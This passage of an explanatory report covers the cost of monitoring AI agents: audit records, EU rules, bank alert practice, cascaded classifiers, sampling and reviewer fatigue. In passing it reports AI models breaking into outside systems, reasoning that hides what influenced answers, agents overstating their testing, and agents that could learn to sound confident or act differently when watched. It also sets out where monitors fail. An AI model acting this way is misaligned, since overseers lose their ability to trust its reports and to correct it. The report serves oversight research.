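Alerts might even fall, because a monitor that depends on a model's written reasoning will flag fewer cases when there is less reasoning to read. The monitor would probably have missed one of the break-ins at Anthropic if the model hadn't written that it was doing harm. A company that saw its alerts drop from seven a day to three might move reviewers to other work when it needed them to read transcripts the monitor had not flagged.

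## What does it take to explain a monitor's decisions to auditors and regulators?

When an auditor asks about an alert that a company closed months ago, the company can explain only what its records show. Even in the fairly simple case of the password alert at the invented software company, the monitor's instructions have changed by the spring, the reviewer has closed hundreds of other alerts, and the engineer may have left.

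| What the auditor asks | Answer for the password alert | Can the company still find out in the spring? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It found a password, logged in to the customer database and counted rows | Only if it kept the transcript |
| Which monitor flagged the run? | The model version, instructions and settings in use that night | Only if it recorded them that night |
| What were the score and the threshold? | 78 and 70 | Only if it recorded them that night |
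| Who made each decision? | The reviewer escalated, the engineer suspended access, the manager restored it | Yes, if each of them used a personal login |
| What did they know at the time? | The engineer didn't yet know that the sales team had always had the password | Only from notes made that day |
| Why did they decide that way? | The engineer thought the agent should have asked | Only from notes, or from the engineer's memory |
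| How did the company treat similar cases? | Other alerts about passwords that agents had found | Yes, if it sorted its alerts by type |

The auditor can't check the original score by running the current monitor. Someone added a line about the password to its instructions after the appeal, so it would probably now give the same transcript a low score. A fair test needs the old instructions, settings and model version, and even then the score may vary a little from run to run. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't run the test.

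The engineer's reasons are even easier to lose. Closing the alert as a false alarm while keeping the agent's access suspended looks contradictory unless the engineer wrote down why. "False alarm" is also a poor label for what security analysts would call a benign trigger. If the company's software offers only the labels "true" and "false", nobody can find similar cases without rereading the closed alerts.

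Software can record everything in the table except what people knew and why they decided as they did. Staff need to write notes on these because some answers can't be reconstructed later. In the net-hours example, notes took 3 minutes per alert, or about 310 hours a year. If an auditor picked 40 alerts a year and staff without notes needed two hours to reconstruct each one, the work would take 80 hours, so the notes would take more time than they saved at the audit. The company should therefore keep them short. At 10 minutes per alert, documentation would rise from 6 hours a week to 20, and the company's weekly saving of 5 hours would become a loss of 9.

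### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will legally require answers to several of these questions for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. In July, an amendment postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

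The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. The Act prescribes no format. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* raises the harder problem of proving months later that nobody has altered the log. One solution is to compute a short code from each day's log and deposit the code with an outside party, since any later change to the log would produce a different code.

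Under the Act, deployers (the organizations that use the system) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That may be too short for AI monitoring. Anthropic discovered its January break-in about seven months later, when a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the logs from the break-in.

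Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that have reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the real evidence of oversight is a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happened. It warns that companies tend to offer an organizational chart instead.

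Providers have to design systems that people can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though Bono's experiment with security analysts suggests that awareness alone may not help much. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which at least doubles the number of checks. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

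These duties would probably not apply to the invented company, because its monitor watches software agents. If the company also used the monitor to judge how well employees supervise their agents, the monitor might count as a high-risk employment system.

### What the official estimates leave out

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed to cost €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost deployers €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The figures drew on a study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study used a labor rate of €32 an hour.

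At that rate, the oversight budget pays for three to five hours a week, enough to triage roughly 36 to 58 alerts at five minutes each if none needs investigation. The company in the net-hours example spent 25 hours a week on review. The estimate may be reasonable for a hiring tool that handles a few applications a day, but a monitor takes more work to oversee as it produces more alerts, and a single range per system doesn't reflect that.

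Critics at the time mostly thought the estimates were too low. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that this calculation misused its study by applying the costs far too broadly, when only a minority of AI systems would count as high-risk. CEPS had a good point about the total, but there is still some reason to doubt the estimated cost per system. CERRE (2025), another Brussels think tank, found that the Commission had significantly underestimated what its data protection law would cost companies, especially small ones.

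### What auditors found at large platforms

The Digital Services Act already requires this kind of explanation. Platforms must send the reasons for their decisions to the public database and to the users affected, and large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion, or says it can't reach one.

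Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, analyzed the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. Auditors could not reach a conclusion on 57 requirements because they lacked evidence, and 48 of those were at Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando. Several of the problems were missing or unreliable records:

- LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps that produced its published moderation figures. Its auditors couldn't verify the figures or design another way to test them.
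- Zalando's auditors applied the company's own method to its own data and got different numbers from the ones it had published.
- Booking.com didn't finish building the function that sends its reasons to the database until April 2024, so the database lacked reasons for some earlier decisions.
- YouTube sent 14% of its reasons later than its own four-day target.

Auditors can also miss gaps in the records. X reported 19,828 automated actions against posts that broke its rules, but did not report using automation in any of its entries in the database. X's auditor still found it compliant with the duty to submit reasons. Zornetta suspects the auditor checked whether X had sent entries but did not compare them with X's other figures.

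This weakness may be common. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that auditors assessed the platforms' handling of large-scale risks mainly by checking that the right processes and documents existed. Its *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had also defined some of the benchmarks used to judge them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to methods from financial auditing. Those methods suit an approval procedure, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, but an AI system's behavior can change with its users and data. The paper recommends that auditors also test the system directly, for example with simulated users.

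Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, report that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% in the second round of audits. Still, 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports received at least one negative opinion, and KPMG found that content moderation duties drew the most. Gjorgjiev and colleagues work for KPMG, which carries out some of these audits. The improvement could mean that platforms moderate better, or that they have become better at documenting what they do.

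Figures for the cost of the audits are hard to find. EU Monitor reports that the Commission spent €50.11 million on enforcing the Act in one reporting period, including €15.23 million on staff. That excludes the auditors' fees and the time platforms' employees spend answering auditors' questions, which may well be the larger expense. Reading the results also takes work. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents lengthy and often hard to understand, and used an AI research tool to search them.

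AI companies are now coming under this system. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore need yearly audits, though it may not have to send reasons to the database, since that duty doesn't apply to Google Search or Bing. The audits cover a company's duties under the DSA, so they wouldn't ordinarily examine how OpenAI monitors its own coding agents.

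In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that would cover AI companies' internal use of their models. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a monitor's measured false-positive rate might lapse whenever the company changes the monitor or the agents. This is sensible, but someone then has to repeat the measurement with new human labels.

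### What banks have learned from closed alerts

Banks have decades of experience with these records. Their software flags transfers that might be money laundering, and a person decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. US examiners have long encouraged banks to document decisions *not* to report. In October 2025, the Treasury's financial crimes unit and the bank regulators clarified that the law doesn't require this, and that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to do it. Many banks will probably keep recording their reasons, since an examiner may still ask about a customer who turns out to be a criminal.

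In 2017, nineteen institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts, according to the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. They employed over 14,000 people to comply with money-laundering rules. If staff spent three minutes writing a reason for each of the other 15.4 million alerts, the notes alone would take about 770,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 370 people.

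The lobby group has an interest in making the burden look heavy. The US Government Accountability Office has less reason to exaggerate. It studied 11 banks and found that their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest banks and under 1% at the largest. AI monitors may also take up a larger share of expenses at small companies, because many of the records cost about as much to set up for a hundred runs a day as for a hundred thousand.

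Banks also have to check the models that raise the alerts. From 2011, a US guidance letter known as SR 11-7 set out how. In April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models. Under the new guidance, a bank should normally validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep watching for deterioration. The experts who challenge the model should be independent and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

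It is hard to check a money-laundering monitor's outputs against reality, because banks seldom learn whether a report was right. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. A company with its own AI agents can check more easily, since it can often ask the person the agent was working for.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable in itself. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". So if a bank replaces a statistical alert model with a language model, the detailed guidance no longer covers the system, although the bank's general duty to manage risk still applies. The regulators plan to ask for information on such systems, according to KPMG.

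More spending on AI has not yet done much to reduce false positives in bank surveillance. Bacudo (2026), in *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay*, reports on a survey by the research firm 1LoD. In it, 52% of firms called false positives a highly significant problem, more than for any other problem, and only 7% said the same of regulatory pressure. The problem of false positives had not meaningfully improved since 2024. The survey covered the monitoring of employees' communications, not money laundering, and was sponsored by Shield, which sells software that it says cuts alert noise to about a third.

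### When the written reason isn't the real one

An AI monitor can give auditors a written reason for every flag, but that reason may not describe what led to the score, because a language model produces explanations in the same way as any other text. Simpler systems can also give inaccurate explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok, which tells users why it recommends a video. The explanation "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything.

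In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. Its researchers gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. That model is long out of date, but newer ones are better at controlling what their reasoning shows, so there is little reason to assume that the problem has gone away. In Kezendirane's test, the small monitor gave false reasons even for correct flags.

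An auditor should therefore test the monitor's stated reason. Suppose the monitor wrote that it flagged the run because the agent used a password nobody had given it. The auditor could remove that login from a copy of the transcript and run the original monitor on both versions several times. If the edited copy still scores about 78, something else probably caused the flag. A drop in the score would support the stated reason but not prove it, because the edit might also have removed other suspicious details. The model runs cost little, but a person has to choose the edits and interpret the results.

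Reviewers' notes can be just as unreliable. A tired reviewer may paste "read transcript, no concern" into every alert. If the log shows that she had the transcript of a forty-minute run open for eight seconds, the auditor knows not to rely on her note.

### The moral crumple zone

That log would also make it easy to blame the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote *Repairing Innovation*, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

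One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had relied on the control room's instruments.

Alert reviewers are in a similar position. Suppose a reviewer closes an alert after two minutes, and the agent turns out to have copied customer data to an outside server. The record contains her name, the time and her mistake. It may not show that a manager set a threshold that produced twice as many alerts as the team could read, or that an executive refused to hire more reviewers. An auditor would find a clear error by one person, and the company might retrain her and leave the threshold unchanged.

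Better records can show who else was responsible. The record of each closed alert could include how long the queue was at the time, how many alerts the reviewer had already handled that day, and who approved the threshold. Software can add all of this without taking up the reviewer's time.

A signature also doesn't show that the reviewer could have decided differently. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that rules require companies to demonstrate that reviewers can override the system, not just that a reviewer is present. A company could provide evidence of this by planting alerts with wrong verdicts and recording how often reviewers overrule them. It could also record whether anyone then reverses the reviewers' decisions without explanation.

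### What the paperwork is good for

Preparing records for outsiders can reveal errors that nobody was looking for. Anthropic found its January break-in while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation. Booking.com told its auditors it had found cases where it hadn't sent reasons to users and the Commission, and Meta reported that it had miscalculated figures about its moderators. The companies might have found some of these problems anyway, but probably later.

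The records can also help reviewers. The public knows how far TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff because the DSA makes platforms publish the headcount. Inside a company, workload complaints are easy to dismiss until someone can show how many alerts arrived and how long reviewers had for each. From December 2027, reviewers of high-risk systems in the EU will also be able to cite Article 26 of the AI Act, which entitles them to the authority and support they need.

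If the records show a backlog growing week after week and an auditor may read them, the manager has to hire someone, raise the threshold or explain in writing why neither was necessary.

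## Can AI triage and better system design remove the work?

Besides hiring reviewers or raising the threshold, a company with a growing backlog can put a second AI check between the monitor and the reviewers, let software answer approval requests, or restrict what its agents can do. Other remedies, such as better schedules for reviewers, make the hours of review more useful without reducing them much.

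### A second AI check

In a cascade, a second AI check reads only what the first monitor flags. At the lower threshold in the million-session example, that is 900 true alerts and 49,950 false ones a day. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 810 true alerts and about 2,500 false ones, which takes 46 people to review instead of about 700. But the second check closes 90 true alerts, so the company misses 190 harmful sessions instead of 100.

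| Invented example, per day | Alerts that reach people | Reviewers | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no second check | 50,850 | about 700 | 100 |
| Stricter threshold, no second check | 1,599 | about 22 | 400 |
| Lower threshold, second check keeps 5% of false alerts | about 3,310 | about 46 | 190 |
| Lower threshold, second check keeps 50% of false alerts | about 25,800 | about 360 | 190 |

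The stricter threshold needs even fewer people than the cascade but misses twice as many harmful sessions. Switching from the stricter threshold to the cascade adds about 40 minutes of review for each additional harmful session caught, compared with nearly 14 hours when the threshold was lowered without a second check.

A real cascade has almost the same proportions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt, so it wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage uses the same model and nearly the same prompt but reasons before it answers. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of harmless actions, so about 5% of the first stage's false alarms remain.

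The full cascade also missed more dangerous actions than the first stage did, 17% compared with 6.6% of 52 examples from real sessions. With so few examples, the full cascade's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The second check also needs its own instructions, labels and threshold, and someone has to find out which alerts it wrongly closes. In the invented example, it closes about 47,500 alerts a day, of which 1 in 528 is real. To find 30 of the real ones by reading closed alerts at random, all 46 reviewers would need almost five days.

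### When two checks make the same mistakes

The saving depends on how many of the first check's false alarms the second check filters out. If it filters out only half, the company needs about 360 reviewers, nearly eight times as many as with a good second check.

Both monitors make some of the same mistakes partly because they read the same transcript. If the transcript doesn't show that the sales team may use a password, a second model has no more evidence than the first. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that some kinds of harm, such as behaving differently when watched, consist of a difference between two runs, so no monitor, however capable, can find them in one transcript.

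Running the task again and comparing the two results can supply the missing evidence, but it also creates more alerts. In the tests, a narrow comparison caught 99.7% of data leaks through the expected channel but only 1.4% of those through an incidental one. A broader comparison caught 90.4% of the incidental leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

Models may also make the same mistakes because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, and more so among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. So if a company replaces both of its monitors with better ones, the new monitors may make fewer mistakes in total but have a larger share of them in common.

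Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is r, then k judges are worth this many independent ones:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

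The correlation between the judges was 0.391, so the nine of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges of the same quality should have been right about 94% of the time.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so models that share a reasonable minority reading are counted as making the same error. But models' errors are also correlated on forecasting questions, which have definite answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

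*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the closest test of a cascade. It compared cheap classifiers, which return only probabilities, with language models that explain their verdicts, on material such as essays and chemistry answers. When one classifier was most confident and wrong, the language models made the same mistake 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. They saved money, however, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

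These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's cascade, where one model removed most of its own false alarms, but the two involve different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's first stage answers quickly and blocks uncertain cases, so many of its mistakes disappear when the model reasons through the case. Rao and Callison-Burch studied mistakes made with confidence. A second check of the same kind probably helps much more with quick, uncertain mistakes than with confident ones. A company can find out which kind it has by having people read a few hundred of the false alerts that remain after the second check.

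A second check in a cascade also can't recover the 100 harmful sessions that the first monitor missed, because it runs only on sessions the first one flagged. The company could instead run both monitors on all traffic. If the second monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and its misses are independent of the first monitor's, it would find 90 of the missing 100. If it also missed 86% of those sessions, it would find 14. In either case, its false alarms would add to the queue.

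Agreement between monitors is therefore weak evidence that a session is harmless. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently share an error, they don't contradict each other, so a check for disagreement won't find it.

### Reading a random sample

With random sampling, the company decides in advance how many transcripts people can read, then picks them from all sessions regardless of the monitor's scores. Reading 1,600 a day takes about 22 people. The sample can stay that size whether the agents run a million sessions or a hundred million, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many transcripts people read.

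This works well for common behavior. If 2% of sessions contain severe overselling, the reviewers will find about 32 cases in a day, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 1.3% and 2.7%. They can also compare this month's agents with last month's without worrying that a change to the monitor caused any difference.

But when harm is rare, with a base rate of 0.1%, the 1,600 transcripts contain 1.6 harmful ones on average. The chance that they contain none is 0.999 to the power of 1,600, or about 20%. On a day with none, the company can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 0.2%, which still allows 1,900 harmful sessions. If the same 22 people instead read the alerts at the stricter threshold, 600 of the sessions they read are harmful.

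After 30 days, the sample contains about 48 harmful sessions, and the company can estimate the base rate at between roughly 0.07% and 0.13%. That estimate is useful, but nearly all of the 30,000 or so harmful sessions that month went unread. If one of the million sessions in a day is catastrophic, the chance that anyone reads it is 1 in 625.

A company can improve on this by sampling more heavily where the monitor's scores are higher. It might read 1 in 10 sessions that score just below the threshold and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, then count each harmful session in the second group as 1,000. The estimate remains unbiased but becomes noisy, since finding one more harmful session in the second group adds 1,000 to the total.

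Readers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they miss 30% of harmful sessions, as people did with rare tools in the luggage experiment, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 0.07%. The company can correct for this by planting known cases in the sample, but that adds to the reading.

### Choosing which cases people judge

The simplest way to divide cases between AI and people is to give people the ones the AI is least sure about. A method called learning to defer also accounts for how well a person is likely to do on each case. A case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the reviewer, whose time is then better spent on something else.

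*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to fraud alerts. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each alert is to be fraud and how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. It then assigns the whole batch to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding any analyst's capacity.

DeCCaF was tested on synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat an earlier method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning alerts at random. In two scenarios, its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance.

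The better decisions didn't save the analysts any time. The nine analysts and the AI each handled about a tenth of the alerts, and random assignment would have kept the analysts just as busy. A company could try to use the better decisions to employ fewer analysts, but the test doesn't show how many fewer it would need.

DeCCaF also needs a record of each analyst's past decisions, about 2,900 per analyst in the test, along with the correct answer for each case. Banks often learn the answer when a customer reports a loss. When an AI agent has quietly weakened a check on its own work, the problem may go unreported, so people would have to work out the correct answers themselves.

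Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will get worse. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether the analysts' abilities had changed.

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst gives the last case of the day the same care as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts how many cases a person has judged and models their accuracy as rising slightly during a warm-up, then falling. It learns when to send a case to the person and when to let the AI decide, within a set limit on the person's workload.

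FALCON outperformed the other methods on all four sets of images. On the best known, Cifar100, its accuracy averaged 74.0% across different ways of dividing the work, against 71.0% for the next best method. When the researchers trained each method for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by less than one percentage point with people who hardly tired and by five points with people who tired quickly.

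These experiments also used simulated people. One test used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but the simulated readers were sorting images of colon tissue. As in Turan's simulation, nobody recovers during a session, and every case is equally tiring. The results are good evidence that a system can adapt to a known fatigue curve. A company would first have to measure its own reviewers' curve, and giving them breaks might be simpler.

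### Replacing approval prompts with a classifier

Anthropic has gone further and taken people out of most approvals. Claude Code traditionally asked users before running a command or changing a file, and they accepted 93% of these prompts, according to the company's first account of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

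In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, since users can review and undo the edits. A classifier judges most other actions. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to take over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This saves labor because the agent can usually deal with a false alarm by trying again, without anyone's help. A monitor that reads finished transcripts can't hand its false alarms back to the agent, because the run is already over.

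To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, and adding a tester's review after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

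The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Developers with a real customer database at stake may look more carefully, so they would probably catch more than 13.6%. Even at three times that rate, they would do much worse than the classifier.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less dangerous work. The sessions were also graded by an AI model. In a separate test, the safety lab Apollo Research attacked the classifier for two weeks. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic made changes and 7% afterward.

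Some of the saved work returns later as code review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes for others to review), so reviewers have about 25% more to read if nothing else changes. At Adobe, for example, one team's agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished pull requests.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he turns auto mode off and checks each review himself.

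### Giving agents less to misuse

If an agent can't reach the customer database, it can't trigger an alert about it. In the invented password case, the company could give the agent a login that reads only the sales tables. The report would still run, and the reviewer, the engineer and the manager would have one fewer alert to handle.

Limits like this can also improve precision without a better monitor. Suppose 600,000 of the company's million daily sessions only need to edit files in one project, where users can undo any damage, and the 1,000 harmful sessions are all among the other 400,000. If the company confines the 600,000 to their projects and monitors only the rest, false alerts at the lower threshold fall from 49,950 to 19,950. Precision rises from 1.8% to 4.3%, and the company needs about 290 reviewers instead of 700.

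The example depends on the company knowing in advance which sessions need more access. Someone has to work that out for every kind of task and update it as tasks change. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer and the network, as safe but high-maintenance for this reason. Every new capability needs configuring, and a task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

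People also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, for example, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and keeps the narrow ones.

Anthropic uses "hard denies" for a few actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the company. The classifier can't approve these actions, whatever the agent's reasons. A user who still wants to do one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This removes a difficult judgment from the queue, but legitimate transfers now take the user more effort.

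Someone must also test that the limits work. A setup mistake gave internet access to the Claude models that broke into outside systems. A company that stops monitoring its confined agents might not notice such a mistake for months. Limits also don't prevent an agent from overstating how well it tested a program, because overstating requires no special access.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

If some review has to remain, employers can organize it better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They propose about two dozen remedies for developers and employers. Their position paper doesn't test any of these remedies, but evidence from other kinds of work supports some of them.

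| Proposal | Evidence | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Half-hour breaks helped Mackworth's participants, but five-minute breaks didn't help in the face-matching task | Cover during breaks |
| Rotation between automated and manual work | A 1996 flight-simulation experiment | Training for more than one task |
| Planted errors | Bursts of known targets helped people find rare ones but led to more false alarms | Preparing and reading the planted cases |
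| Regular practice without AI | Mainly Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade | Hours away from the queue |
| Separating the overseer from those who benefit | Mainly argument | A second person who has to learn the context |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | A new proposal, untested | Analyzing reviewers' behavior |

The 1996 experiment, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, is the most encouraging. People who took an automated task back for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. Reviewing transcripts differs a lot from watching simulated engine gauges, but the idea would be easy to try.

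Role separation matters because the person who approves an agent's actions is often the one waiting for the result. In the password case, the sales team wanted its report and had little reason to look for problems. A separate reviewer has no stake in the report and can judge more impartially. But the reviewer doesn't know that the team has always had the password, and so has to ask the sales team more questions.

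The staff time needed for practice without AI is the easiest to calculate. If each of 22 reviewers practices for half a day a week, the company needs two or three more people to keep up with the alerts. But the reviewers can practice on randomly chosen transcripts, without seeing the monitor's scores. If each reviewer reads for three hours a week, together they would read nearly 800 transcripts, which would also give the company a random sample.

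Measuring reviewers has drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. For example, if a manager treats fast approvals as a sign of carelessness, reviewers can leave transcripts open while they do something else.

### Who checks the checkers

The case that AI will take over most review starts with how well people do it. The 1,053 testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven and got worse as they went on, though an ideal reviewer might beat the classifier. The classifier can check actions before they happen, at any hour and without fatigue. If its false alarms go back to the agent, the queue for people needn't grow with traffic. It also improved within months, while human attention will stay much as it is.

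This argument seems right about routine approvals. It would also take much better evidence about human reviewers to justify bringing them back for clearly dangerous commands. The argument is less convincing where the right answer depends on what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. A better model can't always tell which, and if it asks, a person has to answer.

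The case for keeping people is that, without them, it would be hard to know whether the AI is right. A second model may share the first one's errors, as METR's investigators found when they had one agent check another's summary. Mitchell and colleagues write that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to sound confident, and approvals will then look better even though oversight is getting worse.

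Somebody therefore has to supply answers that don't come from the models. Kohli cites a mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues showing that if a judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. For the random sample, people would still have to read at least 800 transcripts a day, down from 1,600. The limit may not apply when a stronger model watches a weaker one, but a company has no stronger model to watch its best agents.

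The hours people spend testing the AI needn't grow with traffic, so the two cases are easier to reconcile than they look. AI could make nearly all the individual decisions while a fairly constant number of people test it. Their work would be harder than today's triage, because they would no longer spend most of the day on easy decisions.

The 52 real dangerous actions Anthropic used to test the classifier came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode is now the default for Claude Code inside the company, so employees see fewer prompts and have fewer chances to refuse an action, which leaves fewer real examples to collect. To keep testing the classifier on real mistakes, Anthropic will increasingly have to pay people to look for them.
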